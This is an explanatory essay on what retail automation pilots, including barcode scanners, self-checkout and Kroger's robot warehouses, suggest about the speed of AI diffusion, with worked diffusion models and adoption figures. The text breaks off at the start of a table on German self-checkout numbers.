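# What retail automation pilots show about how fast AI will spread

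## What do retail pilots have to do with the speed of AI?

Retail automation uses machines and software to do the work of shop and warehouse staff, such as taking payment, counting stock and picking goods for online orders. Retailers have tried such machines for about fifty years, and how well a machine worked has been a poor guide to how widely it spread. In late 2025 Kroger, the largest grocer in the United States, announced that it would close three warehouses where robots assembled grocery orders, and take charges of about $2.6 billion as a result. The robots could pick groceries, but the warehouses had too few orders to pay for them, a former Kroger executive told the trade publication Grocery Dive. Self-checkout, where customers scan and pay for their own goods at a fixed terminal, has a worse reputation but has spread much further. Some critics call it a failed experiment, according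 to the business-school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, but a University of Leicester study of 39 retailers, published in 2026, found that customers use it for 54% of transactions in the stores that have it.

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same gap between when a machine can do a job and when it is in general use. They need to estimate both when an AI system will be able to do a given task and how long it will then take for enough people or firms to use it for the effects to show.

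In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) divide the path from an AI capability to its effects into three stages. In the first, the capability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, widely used products and workflows include it. In the third, productivity, jobs or security measurably change. They give the example of a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, since they are predicting different events. They also observe that most forecasting methods address the first stage and fewer directly address the later ones.

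Retail pilots can help explain the delay between an AI system being able to do a task and its widespread use, but not when it will gain that ability. Economists call the spread of a technology through the firms, sites or people that could use it *diffusion*. The *deployment lag* is the time between a technology working in real use and its reaching a stated share of those potential users. The usual historical comparison is the electrification of American factories. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Retail offers smaller, more recent cases, and it is often possible to see what delayed deployment.

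### Four things that "it works" can mean

Measuring a lag from the point when a machine "works" is imprecise, because the word can mean four things. It can mean that the machine works in a demonstration, on a task and in a room that its maker has chosen. It can mean that the machine works in a live shop, with ordinary staff, impatient customers and goods that haven't been specially arranged. This is much harder. For example, the Leicester study lists awkward items, unfamiliar screens and fiddly barcodes among the reasons why goods leave self-checkouts unpaid for. To a finance director, it means that the machine pays for itself, so that the savings or extra sales at a site exceed the cost of buying, maintaining and supervising it and covering the losses it causes. The most demanding meaning is that the machine pays for itself at every site where the firm might put it.

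To see how much the choice matters, suppose that half of all suitable shops have a certain machine 18 years after its first demonstration.

| Meaning of "it works" | Year in which the machine gets there | Lag until half of shops have it |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a demonstration | 0 | 18 years |
| Works in a live shop | 3 | 15 years |
| Pays for itself at some sites | 8 | 10 years |
| Pays at every suitable site | 16 | 2 years |

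Every row covers the same history, so someone arguing that technology spreads slowly can correctly quote 18 years, and someone arguing the reverse can correctly quote two. The last row may have no answer, because many machines never pay off everywhere. Whether Kroger's warehouse robots pay off, for example, depends on the population around the building. The system came from Ocado, a British online grocer and technology company, and Grocery Dive describes the model as highly successful for Ocado in Britain. Kroger plans to keep using the automated warehouses in areas where demand is denser, according to the trade magazine Chain Store Age.

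The figures for AI have the same ambiguity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need three to five more years before widespread deployment. The coding figure is measured from a product's release and the medical figure from a research result, so they don't directly compare how fast the two sectors adopt AI. If both were measured from the laboratory, the coding figure would be longer and the two sectors would look more alike.

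The end of the lag has to be defined as carefully as its beginning. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compared two measures of generative AI use. About 40% of American adults use it, but it takes up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Diffusion therefore looks well advanced when measured by users but hardly begun when measured by hours. The 54% figure for self-checkout also depends on what is counted. According to the trade magazine Convenience Store, it covers only stores where the terminals are available, at retailers that shared their data. A count that included shops without terminals would be lower.

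The date a machine enters a live shop is probably the best starting point for comparing technologies. Demonstration dates depend on when a maker wants publicity, and firms seldom publish the date a machine became profitable. But this choice counts as delay the years in which a machine did its job and lost money, and some would say that such a machine did not yet work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) makes roughly this argument about AI in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks that people blame slow diffusion when the real trouble is that the models cannot yet do most of what firms would pay for. On his account, the delay for most office work had not yet begun when he wrote.

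### Pilots, rollouts and what comes after

A *pilot* is a trial of a technology at a few sites, run to decide whether to extend it. When Kroger announced its closures, Amazon was running a pilot at a Whole Foods Market store in Pennsylvania, where a compact automated system assembled online orders. A *rollout* extends a technology from the pilot sites to most or all of the firm's suitable sites. Kroger was building out its network of robot warehouses until September 2023, when it paused to see whether the sites already open would meet its performance benchmarks. Such a pause is easy to mistake for a *rollback*, which is the removal or restriction of a technology after its deployment. Walmart made a small rollback when it removed self-checkout machines from a few stores. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, noted that such removals made headlines while the wider industry seemed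 determined to keep the machines.

Headlines like that are one reason to count machines. The *installed base* is the number in place on a given date. Kroger's closures left five of its automated centres open, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, so its installed base fell from eight to five, a serious retreat but still some way from abandonment. *Shipments* are the number of machines that makers deliver in a year. If a chain scraps a thousand old checkout terminals and buys a thousand new ones, shipments rise by a thousand but the installed base doesn't change.

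Counting firms can mislead in another way. A survey that asks whether Kroger uses a certain machine will record a yes once one of its more than 2,700 supermarkets has it, even if none of the others do. The spread of a technology from a firm's first site to the rest is called *within-firm diffusion*, and it can take longer than the firm's original decision. The pattern also occurs outside retail. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms that use ChatGPT, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". After a firm has obtained access, it still has to find valuable uses, get its workers to take them up and fit the tool into existing routines.

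*Shrink* is stock that a shop should have but does not, because of theft, error or damage. Retailers usually give it as a percentage of sales. Customers add to it when they deliberately leave an item unscanned, or when they wrongly believe it has scanned. Self-checkout makes both easier, and in the Leicester study, store losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after its introduction. The rise is proportional, so a shop that had been losing 1% of its sales would now lose 1.22%. That increase matters because grocers keep so little of each sale as profit.

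### Why shops are a useful test

Thin margins are much of the reason to look at retail. A software company with large profits can keep an unprofitable experiment going for years because its managers like it. Some grocers have done this too, but the cost soon shows in their accounts, and a listed company then has to tell its shareholders. This is why the cost of Kroger's mistake is public.

Chains also run hundreds or thousands of sites that sell similar goods in similar ways, so a researcher can compare shops that have a machine with shops that do not. The study behind the 22% figure also made this comparison, and The Grocer, a British trade magazine, reports that losses were 33% higher in stores with self-checkout than in those without. The two figures need not conflict, because losses may keep growing after the first year, or chains may have put the terminals in stores that would have lost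 more stock anyway. Researchers can at least try to separate these explanations with data from thousands of shops, which they could not do with a single factory or hospital.

Customers also affect how fast retail automation spreads, because they can shop elsewhere if they dislike it. A retail expert warned in Knowledge at Wharton that chains that cut staff and push customers towards self-checkout will annoy them until they stop coming, especially if prices don't fall. Few technologies depend so directly on whether customers accept them. An office worker whose employer has bought an AI tool has much less freedom to refuse it, though the employer's clients may have more.

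### Where shops can mislead

Most retail automation relies on heavy equipment. A robot warehouse needs land, a building and years of orders to recover its cost, and it can't be moved if it is in the wrong place. Software has none of these problems. Sarma and colleagues note that cloud services can distribute a program almost at once, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching. Kroger has turned to both kinds of automation. In October 2026 it announced that it would cut 3,000 corporate jobs as it makes more use of AI, according to ABC News' *Kroger to lay off 3K corporate employees over 3 years* (2026). Using AI for corporate work requires no new warehouses, but Kroger still spread the cuts over three years. That may reflect the pace of the technology or simply the pace at which a large employer prefers to cut staff.

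Press reports also overrepresent the launches of pilots, because firms publicize them and tend to end pilots quietly. Company statements made during a pilot are not much more reliable. In 2024, months after Kroger had paused its robot warehouses to check their performance, it announced new equipment for them, and less than a year before the closures it was still planning to expand the network. Kroger also disclosed bad news, including the pause and the later closure of three supporting facilities that had missed its benchmarks, but someone who saw only the hopeful announcements would have misjudged how the project was going.

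Even an accurate count of pilots is hard to interpret. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI while the technology is improving quickly, argues that a company with many disconnected trials may be failing to commit or may be building useful skill, and that an outsider cannot tell which from its deployments. A large deployment doesn't prove success either, since the firm may have committed too early to a system that cannot absorb later advances. In the paper's model, waiting can be the sensible choice. A grocer choosing checkout terminals has less to gain by waiting than a bank choosing among AI models, so the delay in AI adoption may come partly from a kind of waiting that is rare in retail.

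There are also only six cases: barcode scanners, self-checkout, checkout-free shops (where cameras and sensors record what customers take and the shop charges them as they leave), shelf-scanning robots, voice ordering and robot warehouses. An average of six cases is not very reliable, and these six are not fully independent. Some chains tried several of these technologies, and some made their plans during the pandemic, when the industry predicted more online grocery shopping than has happened.

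### The two expectations

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he expected AI to spread "much faster than previous technologies have, but not infinitely fast." Anthropic (2025) estimated that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that the internet took about five years to reach. Patel expects AI that could learn a job as a person does to spread even faster, and he thinks firms would find it easier to take on than a new employee.

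The other expectation is that AI will spread more slowly, at a pace set by firms, customers and institutions, however good the models become. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still name human and organisational change as the main bottleneck.

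Both camps expect some delay but disagree about its length and cause. Retail pilots are most informative about the cause. If machines spread slowly because steel and floor space are expensive, the delay has little bearing on software, but AI may well face the same problems if the reason was that customers balked, losses rose or managers could not make the machines profitable at the next site.

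## How do diffusion models work, and did they fit the barcode scanner?

The share of shops with a new machine usually follows an S-curve over time. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the *saturation level*, where it levels off. Economists have two main explanations for this curve. Either firms copy one another, or each firm buys the machine once it would be profitable. Economists also use a statistical method, the hazard model, to work out which firms buy first. The barcode scanner is a good test of these models because it started in a handful of American supermarkets in 1974 and its spread is complete.

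### Spread by contact

In a contact model, adoption spreads much as an infection does. Shops that have the machine give other shops the idea, or at least the confidence, to buy one. At the start few shops can do this, and at the end few are left to convince, so growth is fastest in the middle. The standard version is the logistic curve:

S(t) = S∗ / (1 + exp(−β(t − τ)))

Here S(t) is the number of adopters at time t, and S∗ is the number at saturation. *The diffusion of barcode scanning in European retailing* (Beck, Grajek and Wey, 2005) explains the other two terms. The term τ is the date when adoption reaches half of saturation, and changing it moves the whole curve earlier or later. The term β sets the speed, so the number of adopters grows at a rate of about β a year when there are few adopters, and at half that rate at the midpoint. With a β of 0.4, getting from 10% to 90% of saturation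 takes 11 years.

The logistic curve can't explain the first adopter, who has nobody to copy. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model that does explain it. If F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who already have the machine, the chance that one of the rest adopts it in a given year is p + qF(t). Here p is the chance that a firm buys the machine without seeing anyone else use it, perhaps because of an advertisement, and q measures the strength of copying. When p is zero, Bass's model becomes the logistic curve.

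Suppose that 1,000 shops will eventually buy a machine, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.3.

| Shops that have it | Yearly chance for each remaining shop | Remaining shops | New adopters a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 4% | 900 | 36 |
| 483 | 15.5% | 517 | 80 |
| 800 | 25% | 200 | 50 |
| 950 | 29.5% | 50 | 15 |

The chance that a shop without the machine adopts it keeps rising, but fewer and fewer such shops remain. New adoption is (p + qF)(1 − F), which peaks when F = (q − p)/2q, or 48.3% here. It reaches that peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 3.40/0.31, or just under 11 years. After five years, only 107 of the 1,000 shops have the machine, so it could easily be mistaken for a failure.

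To speed up diffusion in this model, a maker has to make the machine more visible. Doubling p, say with more advertising, moves the peak from year 11 to about year 8.5. Doubling q, perhaps by helping early users share their results, moves it to about year 7. The formula doesn't include the machine's price.

### Spread by profit

In a threshold model, adoption can follow an S-curve even if firms don't copy each other. Each firm buys a machine when the savings would justify the cost. A checkout system costs a small shop nearly as much as a large one but saves it less, so large shops buy first. If the price then falls steadily, the few giant shops are followed by the many mid-sized ones, then by the few small ones left, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again.

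Fletcher, Trieb and Edwards (1984), in *Economic Evaluation of Scanning*, calculated such a threshold for small American grocers. They estimated that scanning saved at least 1% of sales, and the trade customarily expected an investment to pay for itself within five years. The first scanning systems cost at least $150,000, so a shop needed annual sales of $3 million to recover the cost in five years from savings of 1%. By 1984 a five-lane shop could install scanning for $75,000, which halves the threshold to $1.5 million. Fletcher and colleagues then allowed for tax, running costs and the lower value of later savings, and concluded that annual sales of $3 million would be enough at the new price. The trade's rule of thumb was still $100,000 a week, or $5.2 million a year.

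To speed up adoption, someone who believes this model would cut the machine's price, lend shops the money to buy it or make it save more. Higher wages would also help, because each hour of labour saved would be worth more. Advertising would not help in shops where the machine loses money.

Unfortunately, the shape of the curve doesn't reveal which model is right, because both can produce the same S. That takes data on individual firms, and this is where hazard models come in. The hazard is the chance that a firm which has not yet adopted will do so in the next month or year. The usual form is

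h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline that all firms share, the x's are characteristics such as store size or local wages, and the b's are what the researcher estimates. If exp(b) is 1.5 for some characteristic, a firm that has it is 50% more likely to adopt at any given moment than a similar firm that does not. Bass's p + qF(t) is also a hazard, but the same one for every firm. A hazard model doesn't come with its own recipe for faster diffusion. It can suggest which conditions to change or which firms to approach first, provided that the characteristics it picks out really cause adoption and don't just accompany it.

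### The scanner from 1974

Norman Joseph Woodland and Bernard Silver, two graduate students, applied for a patent on a barcode in 1949. Nobody could yet read one reliably, and grocers and manufacturers had no common numbering system for barcodes to encode. *Reading Between the Lines* (Gerena, 2014) recounts how a committee of grocery executives agreed on a code and a symbol by 1973. While the committee was working, the electronics company RCA tested a rival bull's-eye symbol in a Kroger store near Cincinnati.

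On June 26, 1974, a cashier at a Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned a pack of chewing gum. This was a pilot, as Marsh had installed the scanner on a trial basis, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Price Check* (1996). By then, the technology worked in a live shop with some help from the staff. A Pathmark store in New Jersey that began scanning at about the same time could find only 12 products with a printed code, according to an account in the trade paper Supermarket News. It had to make and stick on 250,000 labels a week.

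Industry records cited in *Upstream, Downstream* (Basker and Simcoe, 2020) show that 30 stores were scanning by mid-1975 and that the number of installations had reached 78 a year later. The figures below come from Fletcher and colleagues, except the last, which is from the magazine *Marketing News*.

| Year | Share of US supermarkets with scanners |
|---|---|
| 1974 | under 0.1% |
| 1975 | 0.1% |
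| 1976 | 0.3% |
| 1978 | 1.7% |
| 1981 | 17.1% |
| 1982 | 19.9% |
| 1983 | 22.5% |
| January 1985 | 29% |

The share of supermarkets with scanners jumped by 1981 partly because the industry stopped counting shops with sales under $2 million as supermarkets, which cut the total by 18%. The choice of total mattered even more by the end of 1984, when more than 10,000 stores had scanners. That was 29% of supermarkets but, by Basker and Simcoe's estimate, only about 8% of all grocery stores.

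The halfway date is less certain. An executive at NCR, which made scanners, told Supermarket News that as many as 70% of supermarkets were scanning by about 1986. That is hard to reconcile with 29% in January 1985, when the share had been rising by only a few points a year. The executive may have meant the share of sales, since big shops installed scanners first. Half of supermarkets probably had scanners by some point in the second half of the 1980s, which makes the deployment lag from the Marsh pilot roughly 11 to 15 years. By 1996, according to the Federal Trade Commission, department stores, hardware shops and chemists had adopted them as well. By 2005 food retailers already scanned, and the issue was whether their systems could read a thirteenth digit. The Food Marketing Institute's *New FMI Report Shows Retailer Success with Sunrise 2005 and Data Synchronization* (2005) announced that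 the change had gone well.

### "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed"

At least one leading magazine wrote the scanner off. Brown, in *A History of the Bar Code*, quotes the Business Week headline "The Supermarket Scanner That Failed". Brown worked for the body that runs the code and so had an interest in telling this story, but Harris, in *On This Day*, also reports the headline, citing The New York Times, and dates it to 1976. Harris also cites a later Fortune account that experts had expected 1,000 stores to have scanners by 1976, but only 50 did.

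The rest of the press was less gloomy. In the same year the magazine Creative Computing reprinted an article under the title *Why Supermarkets Are Going Bananas Over Computers*, though it admitted price was an obstacle for many chains. By 1978 Time expected scanners to become as much a staple of supermarkets as potato chips.

Business Week had a reasonable case, given the evidence in 1976. A researcher who interviewed 50 retailers with scanners that year found that 23 reported faster checkouts, 12 reported no gain or a loss, and 15 couldn't tell. Many had never measured their checkout speed before installing scanners. But the magazine was wrong to treat a poor start as proof of failure. Only 0.3% of supermarkets had scanners, which was too few to show whether the technology would fail or take over.

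### Were shops slow, or were they right to wait?

*Raising the Barcode Scanner* (Basker 2012) estimated how much early scanners saved stores. The study matched the scanner installation dates of 3,683 stores to their records in the retail censuses of 1972, 1977 and 1982. Basker compared changes in sales per dollar of payroll at these early adopters with changes at stores that installed scanners slightly later, in 1983 or 1984. A comparison with all other stores would have overstated the scanner's benefit, because early adopters were already larger and more productive.

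Scanners reduced payroll, which raised this measure of labour productivity by about 4.5%. Basker found no rise in sales and could rule out one as large as 10%, although a former IBM employee remembered sales jumping by 10% to 12% within a month of installation. The average store saved about $36,500 a year on payroll, in 1982 dollars. The system cost around $300,000 in the same dollars, so it would have taken more than eight years to pay back, before interest. Many scanners didn't last that long. By the end of 1984, stores had upgraded at least a tenth of the scanners installed by the end of 1983.

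The gain in the first year was only about half as large, probably because managers and cashiers were still getting used to the system. *The impact of scanners on employment in supermarkets*, a paper on the situation in 1979, gives a similar figure from a different source, estimating that a fully equipped store needed 5% less labour.

These results favour the threshold model. Shops held back because early scanners cost more than they saved, then bought them as they became cheaper and better. Two details in Basker's data also support the model. Stores that installed scanners in later waves were smaller than those in earlier waves, as we would expect if the minimum profitable size was falling. Scanners also raised productivity more in stores that relied more on packaged goods, the first products to carry barcodes. The gain was 5.7% in a store that took 70% of its revenue from packaged groceries,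 but only 1.4% in one that took half.

Basker's figures may also explain a puzzling result in the study by Fletcher and colleagues, who calculated that a store with $3 million in sales could afford a scanner but found that hardly any stores of that size were buying one. They put this down to poor information, comfort with the old ways and a habit of waiting to see what others did, all of which belong in a contact model. But their estimate of savings included money from abandoning price stickers, which most stores had not yet done. The average store in Basker's sample had a payroll of $816,000. If payroll was about a tenth of sales, the saving of $36,500 was less than half of 1% of sales, not the 1% to 2% that the industry quoted. At that rate, a $75,000 system in a store with $3 million in sales would take between five and six years to pay back. That is just over the limit, so on these numbers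 the small grocers were right not to buy, though they may also have been cautious.

Scanning should have let shops print each price once, on the shelf, but laws and public feeling kept price stickers on the goods. Unions feared for jobs and consumer groups feared overcharging, and by 1976 six states, including California and New York, required shops with scanners to keep labelling every item, Gerena reports. Even where the law allowed shops to remove the stickers, only half had done so by 1989. The president of a Michigan chain put the cost of labelling at about $25,000 a store each year in 1986, while the Federal Trade Commission cites $154,000 for an average supermarket. Either cost would have mattered to a shop close to the threshold for adopting a scanner.

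### Where one adopter helped the next

The contact model does capture how the value of adopting depends on who else has adopted, which a simple threshold leaves out. A scanner is useful only if products carry codes, and a manufacturer gains little from printing codes that no shop can read, so shops and manufacturers each had a reason to wait for the other. The committee's consultants, McKinsey, estimated that scanning would be cost-effective only when manufacturers had marked three-quarters of their goods and 8,000 supermarkets, about a quarter of the total, had scanners.

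Manufacturers moved sooner. When there were 78 scanner installations, 4,412 manufacturers had already registered for a code. Registration was cheap, starting at a couple of hundred dollars, and a firm could register without printing anything. Basker and Simcoe found that manufacturers became more likely to register when others that sold through the same kinds of shop did so. This need not have been imitation, since codes and scanners each became more valuable as the other spread. Basker put the effect of one more barcoded product at about $28 a year for each store, which adds up across the thousands of products in a supermarket.

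Basker concluded that low profits held scanners back more than the difficulty of getting everyone to move together. The two are hard to separate, though, because the scanner's profits depended on what manufacturers did. The timing gives Basker some support. If McKinsey's threshold of a quarter of supermarkets had been a true tipping point, installations should have taken off after the industry reached it in about 1984. Instead, they took off around 1981, after scanner makers had improved their machines. New models could read smaller codes from 1979, and wet or damaged ones by 1980.

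That improvement is a problem for any model that treats the scanner as one unchanging product. Mulligan and Das (2004), in *Vintage Effects and the Diffusion of Time-Saving Technological Innovations*, studied installations from June 1974 to March 1985 and argued that the technology changed enough to alter how it spread. According to Gerena's summary of their work, stores in richer areas bought the first generation, perhaps because customers there would pay for a faster checkout. Only the later scanners cut costs enough to interest shops whose customers cared mainly about price. Das (2011), in a later version of the research, warns that pooling the generations can give misleading results about what speeds adoption. The effects of household income, the number of earlier adopters and item-pricing laws all differed by generation.

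### Which chains went first

In *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology* (1987), Sharon Levin, Stanford Levin and John Meisel used hazard models to study which firms adopted scanners early. Leading firms with large stores tended to go first, especially where wages and incomes were high and no small group of grocers dominated the market. Firms that did not belong to chains also tended to adopt sooner. A threshold model would predict earlier adoption by firms with large stores and high wages. Later, size and market share mattered less as other firms followed, which fits either falling costs or imitation.

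Levin, Levin and Meisel's second study, *Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion* (1992), used monthly data on 63 grocery chains in 32 large American cities to estimate how fast each chain spread scanners through its own stores and to explain the differences. Chains with larger market shares got their first scanner sooner but took longer to extend scanning to the rest of their stores. Chains that started later than their competitors tended to spread scanners faster.

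Late starters may have rolled out scanners faster because they bought better machines and could learn from other firms' mistakes. A dominant chain also has less to fear from a rival with quicker checkouts, so it can try the machine in a few stores and take its time. A count of firms would have overstated the spread of scanning, since the chains with the largest market shares tended to start early and then go slowly. The two studies also have different implications for someone trying to speed up diffusion. Market leaders were good places to run a first pilot, but their smaller or later rivals were more likely to roll scanners out quickly.

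### A good fit with the wrong ceiling

The logistic curve can describe the past very closely. Beck and colleagues fitted it separately to the yearly number of shops with scanners in ten European countries from 1981 to 1996, and it accounted for at least 98% of the variation in every country. The speeds were fairly similar, with β between 0.31 in the Netherlands and 0.50 in Austria. These values imply that going from 10% to 90% of saturation takes about 14 years in the Netherlands and 9 in Austria. The midpoints all fell between 1992 and 1996.

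The saturation levels varied much more. The model put the eventual share of shops with scanners at 24% in Austria and 1.1% in Italy, with an average of 9.6%. Countries with growing economies or retail sectors ended up with more scanning, and so did those where wages rose, as the threshold model predicts. Strict employment protection had no clear effect. A later version of the research, *Hypermarket Competition and the Diffusion of Retail Checkout Barcode Scanning*, links the growth of hypermarkets to less scanning in the long run, possibly because they drove out the supermarkets that would have bought scanners.

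Some of the gap between countries comes from how each one counts shops, and Italy has a great many small ones. But the estimated ceilings were also too low. By 2005, Beck and colleagues could see small shops using cheap hand-held scanners, and they suggested that their figures described only the first generation of fixed machines. In Ireland, where the estimate was 1.3%, they thought the data might cover only the start of the process. So although the curve matched the past almost perfectly, it was little help in predicting how far scanning would spread.

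The American figures would have misled a forecaster in the same way. On a logistic curve, the share of adopters S grows at a rate of β(1 − S/S∗), where S∗ is the ceiling. From 1976 to 1978, the share of supermarkets with scanners rose from 0.3% to 1.7%, a growth rate of about 0.87 a year, which is close to β because there were so few adopters. From 1981 to 1983, the rate was about 0.14. With S at about 20%, these rates imply a ceiling of about 24%, which the actual share had already passed by January 1985.

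Fletcher and colleagues wrote in February 1984 that the slowdown might suggest saturation but that this was "not the case", because new equipment had brought scanning within reach of smaller shops. They were right that scanning would spread to smaller shops, though too hopeful about how small those shops could be. The saturation level in a contact model is the number of firms that would ever want the machine, and it rises whenever the machine gets cheaper or better. An economist who knew the price of scanners had a better chance of seeing that rise than one who had only the adoption curve. In *The Diffusion of Innovations*, Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki object more generally to routinely assuming a logistic curve, which they think can badly bias estimates of speed. They propose measuring speed with Gini's mean difference, the average gap between the adoption dates of two adopters picked at random,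 which requires no particular curve.

### When adopters give up

In all the models so far, a firm that adopts a machine keeps it for good. The logistic and Bass curves can flatten but never fall, and a standard hazard model includes no data on a firm after it adopts. This assumption mattered little for scanners, because shops that got rid of one usually did so to get a better one. About a quarter of the more than 12,000 installations on record by the end of 1984 were upgrades. The assumption matters more for self-checkout, which some chains have removed from some of their stores.

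The simplest fix is to let some adopters leave. If 10% of the shops with the machine in the earlier example (p = 0.01, q = 0.3) remove it each year but may buy it again later, the number with the machine levels off at about 68% of the original total, where removals balance new purchases. The result looks like an ordinary S-curve with a lower saturation level. Only a record of removals would show that shops were still getting rid of the machine, and lists of installations don't include removals.

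Even this version eventually settles down. *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a model that can boom and then collapse. An AI winter is a period when money and interest leave the field, as in the 1980s. The model follows ten technologies, each linked to about five others, and tracks each one's supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and potential market size (u).

- Supply: dx/dt = bz − dx
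- Demand: dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
- Investment: dz/dt = αxy − cz
- Market size: du/dt = σ × max(0, neighbours' demand − y)

Investment creates supply, which wears out. Demand grows along a logistic curve towards the size of the market, but falls as supply satisfies it. Sales attract more investment. The market for each technology expands when demand for neighbouring technologies exceeds its own, as the market for phone apps grew with the market for phones.

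The outcome depends mainly on α, which governs how strongly sales attract investment, and σ, which governs how quickly growth in one technology enlarges the markets of others. When both are low, demand overshoots a little and then settles. When either is high enough, investment surges until supply exhausts demand. Investment then dries up, and demand recovers in a market that has grown. Booms and busts both tend to get larger with each cycle. The cycles are chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically soon diverge. Eventually demand falls to zero. Roman and Bertolotti think the pattern resembles the trade in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), the digital collectibles that boomed in 2021. They argue that heavy investment makes an AI winter more likely, though not inevitable.

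Roman and Bertolotti gave all ten technologies identical parameters, which they chose to illustrate the model's behaviour and did not estimate from data. The potential market can grow but never shrink, so a technology can't lose ground because a better one replaces it. The resemblance to NFTs rests on charts that look similar. Most importantly, the model contains no individual firms that could adopt a machine, find that it loses money and remove it. Its busts come from overinvestment when supply has already met demand. A grocer with too few orders for its warehouse robots has a different problem, which it would have even if nobody else had invested in robots.

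## How long has self-checkout taken to spread, and how much was removed?

Self-checkout needs barcoded goods, so it could hardly have started before the 1980s, when American supermarkets were still installing barcode scanners. It has spread more slowly than scanners did. More than 30 years after the first machines, American shoppers still take about 60% of their grocery purchases to a cashier, according to Markenson (2026) of the food industry trade association FMI. Several chains have also removed or restricted self-checkout, though often less than headlines suggested.

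### Eleven supermarkets in 1990

The inventor David Humble built one of the first machines from a personal computer, an industrial computer and a video screen, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s Cashier-Less Store Evolved From Self-Checkout Machines*. His company, CheckRobot, found its first customer near Atlanta. Schoenburg (1990) reported for the Associated Press that by May 1990 the machines had been on sale for about a year and were in 11 supermarkets in four American states and Ontario. Georgia was not one of the four states, so the first customer may already have stopped using them.

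Shoppers at a CheckRobot lane scanned their groceries and put them on a conveyor belt, which reversed if they had skipped an item or swapped it for another. They then took a receipt to a cashier to pay, so the machine did only part of the cashier's job. CheckRobot promised that the lanes would ease shops' labour shortage and get shoppers out faster. A spokesman for the food workers' union predicted that customers would be baffled and lines would be slow.

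Howard Schneider, an emergency doctor in Montreal with an engineering degree, wanted grocery shoppers to serve themselves as bank customers did at cash machines. Many supermarket executives turned him down before Price Chopper let him test a machine in Clifton Park, New York, on August 5, 1992. Food Dive counts this as the first self-checkout, presumably because customers using the earlier CheckRobot still had to pay a cashier.

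Kroger installed its first self-checkout machines in the 1990s. Walmart followed late in the decade, according to American Banker's *The state of self-checkout at major retail stores*. But self-checkout was rare until about 2000. In 2001, about 16% of American grocery stores had at least one self-checkout lane, double the share a year earlier, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Call it the real express lane*. By May 2005, 45.6% of food retailers had the machines in at least one store, up from 17.5% in 2002, as Gallagher reported in *Self-Checkout* (2005).

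The 2005 figure counts companies, so it is a poor measure of how many shops had machines. Clemens, a chain of 21 stores in Pennsylvania, counted as an adopter with machines in three of them. A year and a half after its first installation, it had plans for only two more. Clemens was pleased with the machines but was still working out where in the store to put them.

Walmart installed 10,000 self-checkout machines in 1,200 American stores during 2013, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Supermarket self-checkout technology approaching tipping point?* (2014). That was equal to more than a third of the 27,000 machines that manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2012.

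### Shipments surged before the pandemic

The longest series of world figures comes from RBR, a London research firm that is now part of the consultancy Datos Insights. RBR put self-checkout shipments at about 120,000 in 2019, some 50% more than in 2018, according to EuroShop.mag's *COVID-19 pandemic drives self-service technology*. Shipments were therefore already surging before the pandemic, which probably added to the growth. They reached 175,000 in 2020, according to Payments Afrika's *Challengers Gain Share in Buoyant Self-Checkout Market*.

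| Year | Self-checkout machines shipped worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 27,000 |
| 2018 | about 80,000 (worked out from the growth in 2019) |
| 2019 | about 120,000 |
| 2020 | 175,000 |
| 2021 | 200,000 |
| 2022 | just over 193,000 |
| 2023 | about 217,000 |
| 2024 | nearly 205,000 |
| 2025 | nearly 220,000 |

The 2021 figure is from Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Asia-Pacific key as self-checkout technology market booms*, and the 2023 figure is from Payments Dive. The last two are from Datos Insights' *Self-Checkout Market Defies Shrinkage Concerns as Global Adoption Continues* and *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs*.

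Self-checkout shipments fell twice, in 2022 and 2024. The 2022 fall was in China, which still had Covid restrictions. Shipments to the rest of the world rose by 2% that year, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *RBR research flags major investment in self-checkout*. In 2024 the American market shrank while Europe and Latin America grew.

Small changes in the table don't mean much, because RBR seems to revise its figures. It said shipments rose 25% in 2020, which implies that 2019 shipments were about 140,000, not 120,000. It also ranked 2025 second on record, although the 2025 total was higher than any RBR had announced before. Most likely, RBR had raised its figure for 2023, which would make the fall in 2024 at least 7%, not the 6% the table implies.

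Replacements are a bigger problem. Shipments include them, and European chains replaced old hardware "on a massive scale" in 2025, according to Datos Insights. How much this inflates the numbers depends on how long a machine lasts. If machines last seven years, about 80,000 of those shipped in 2025 would have replaced the ones shipped in 2018, leaving 140,000 as additions. If they last five years, 175,000 would have replaced the ones shipped in 2020, leaving 45,000. The number of machines in use would have grown either way, unless shops also scrapped a great many without replacing them.

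### Germany started late

German shops had only 2,150 self-checkout machines in 2015. Walmart had installed nearly five times as many in 2013 alone. The figures below come from the EHI, a retail research institute in Cologne, as reported by Logan in *50 percent more self-checkouts in Germany since 2023*. The growth rates are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Machines in German shops | Average yearly growth since the previous figure |
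|---|---|---|
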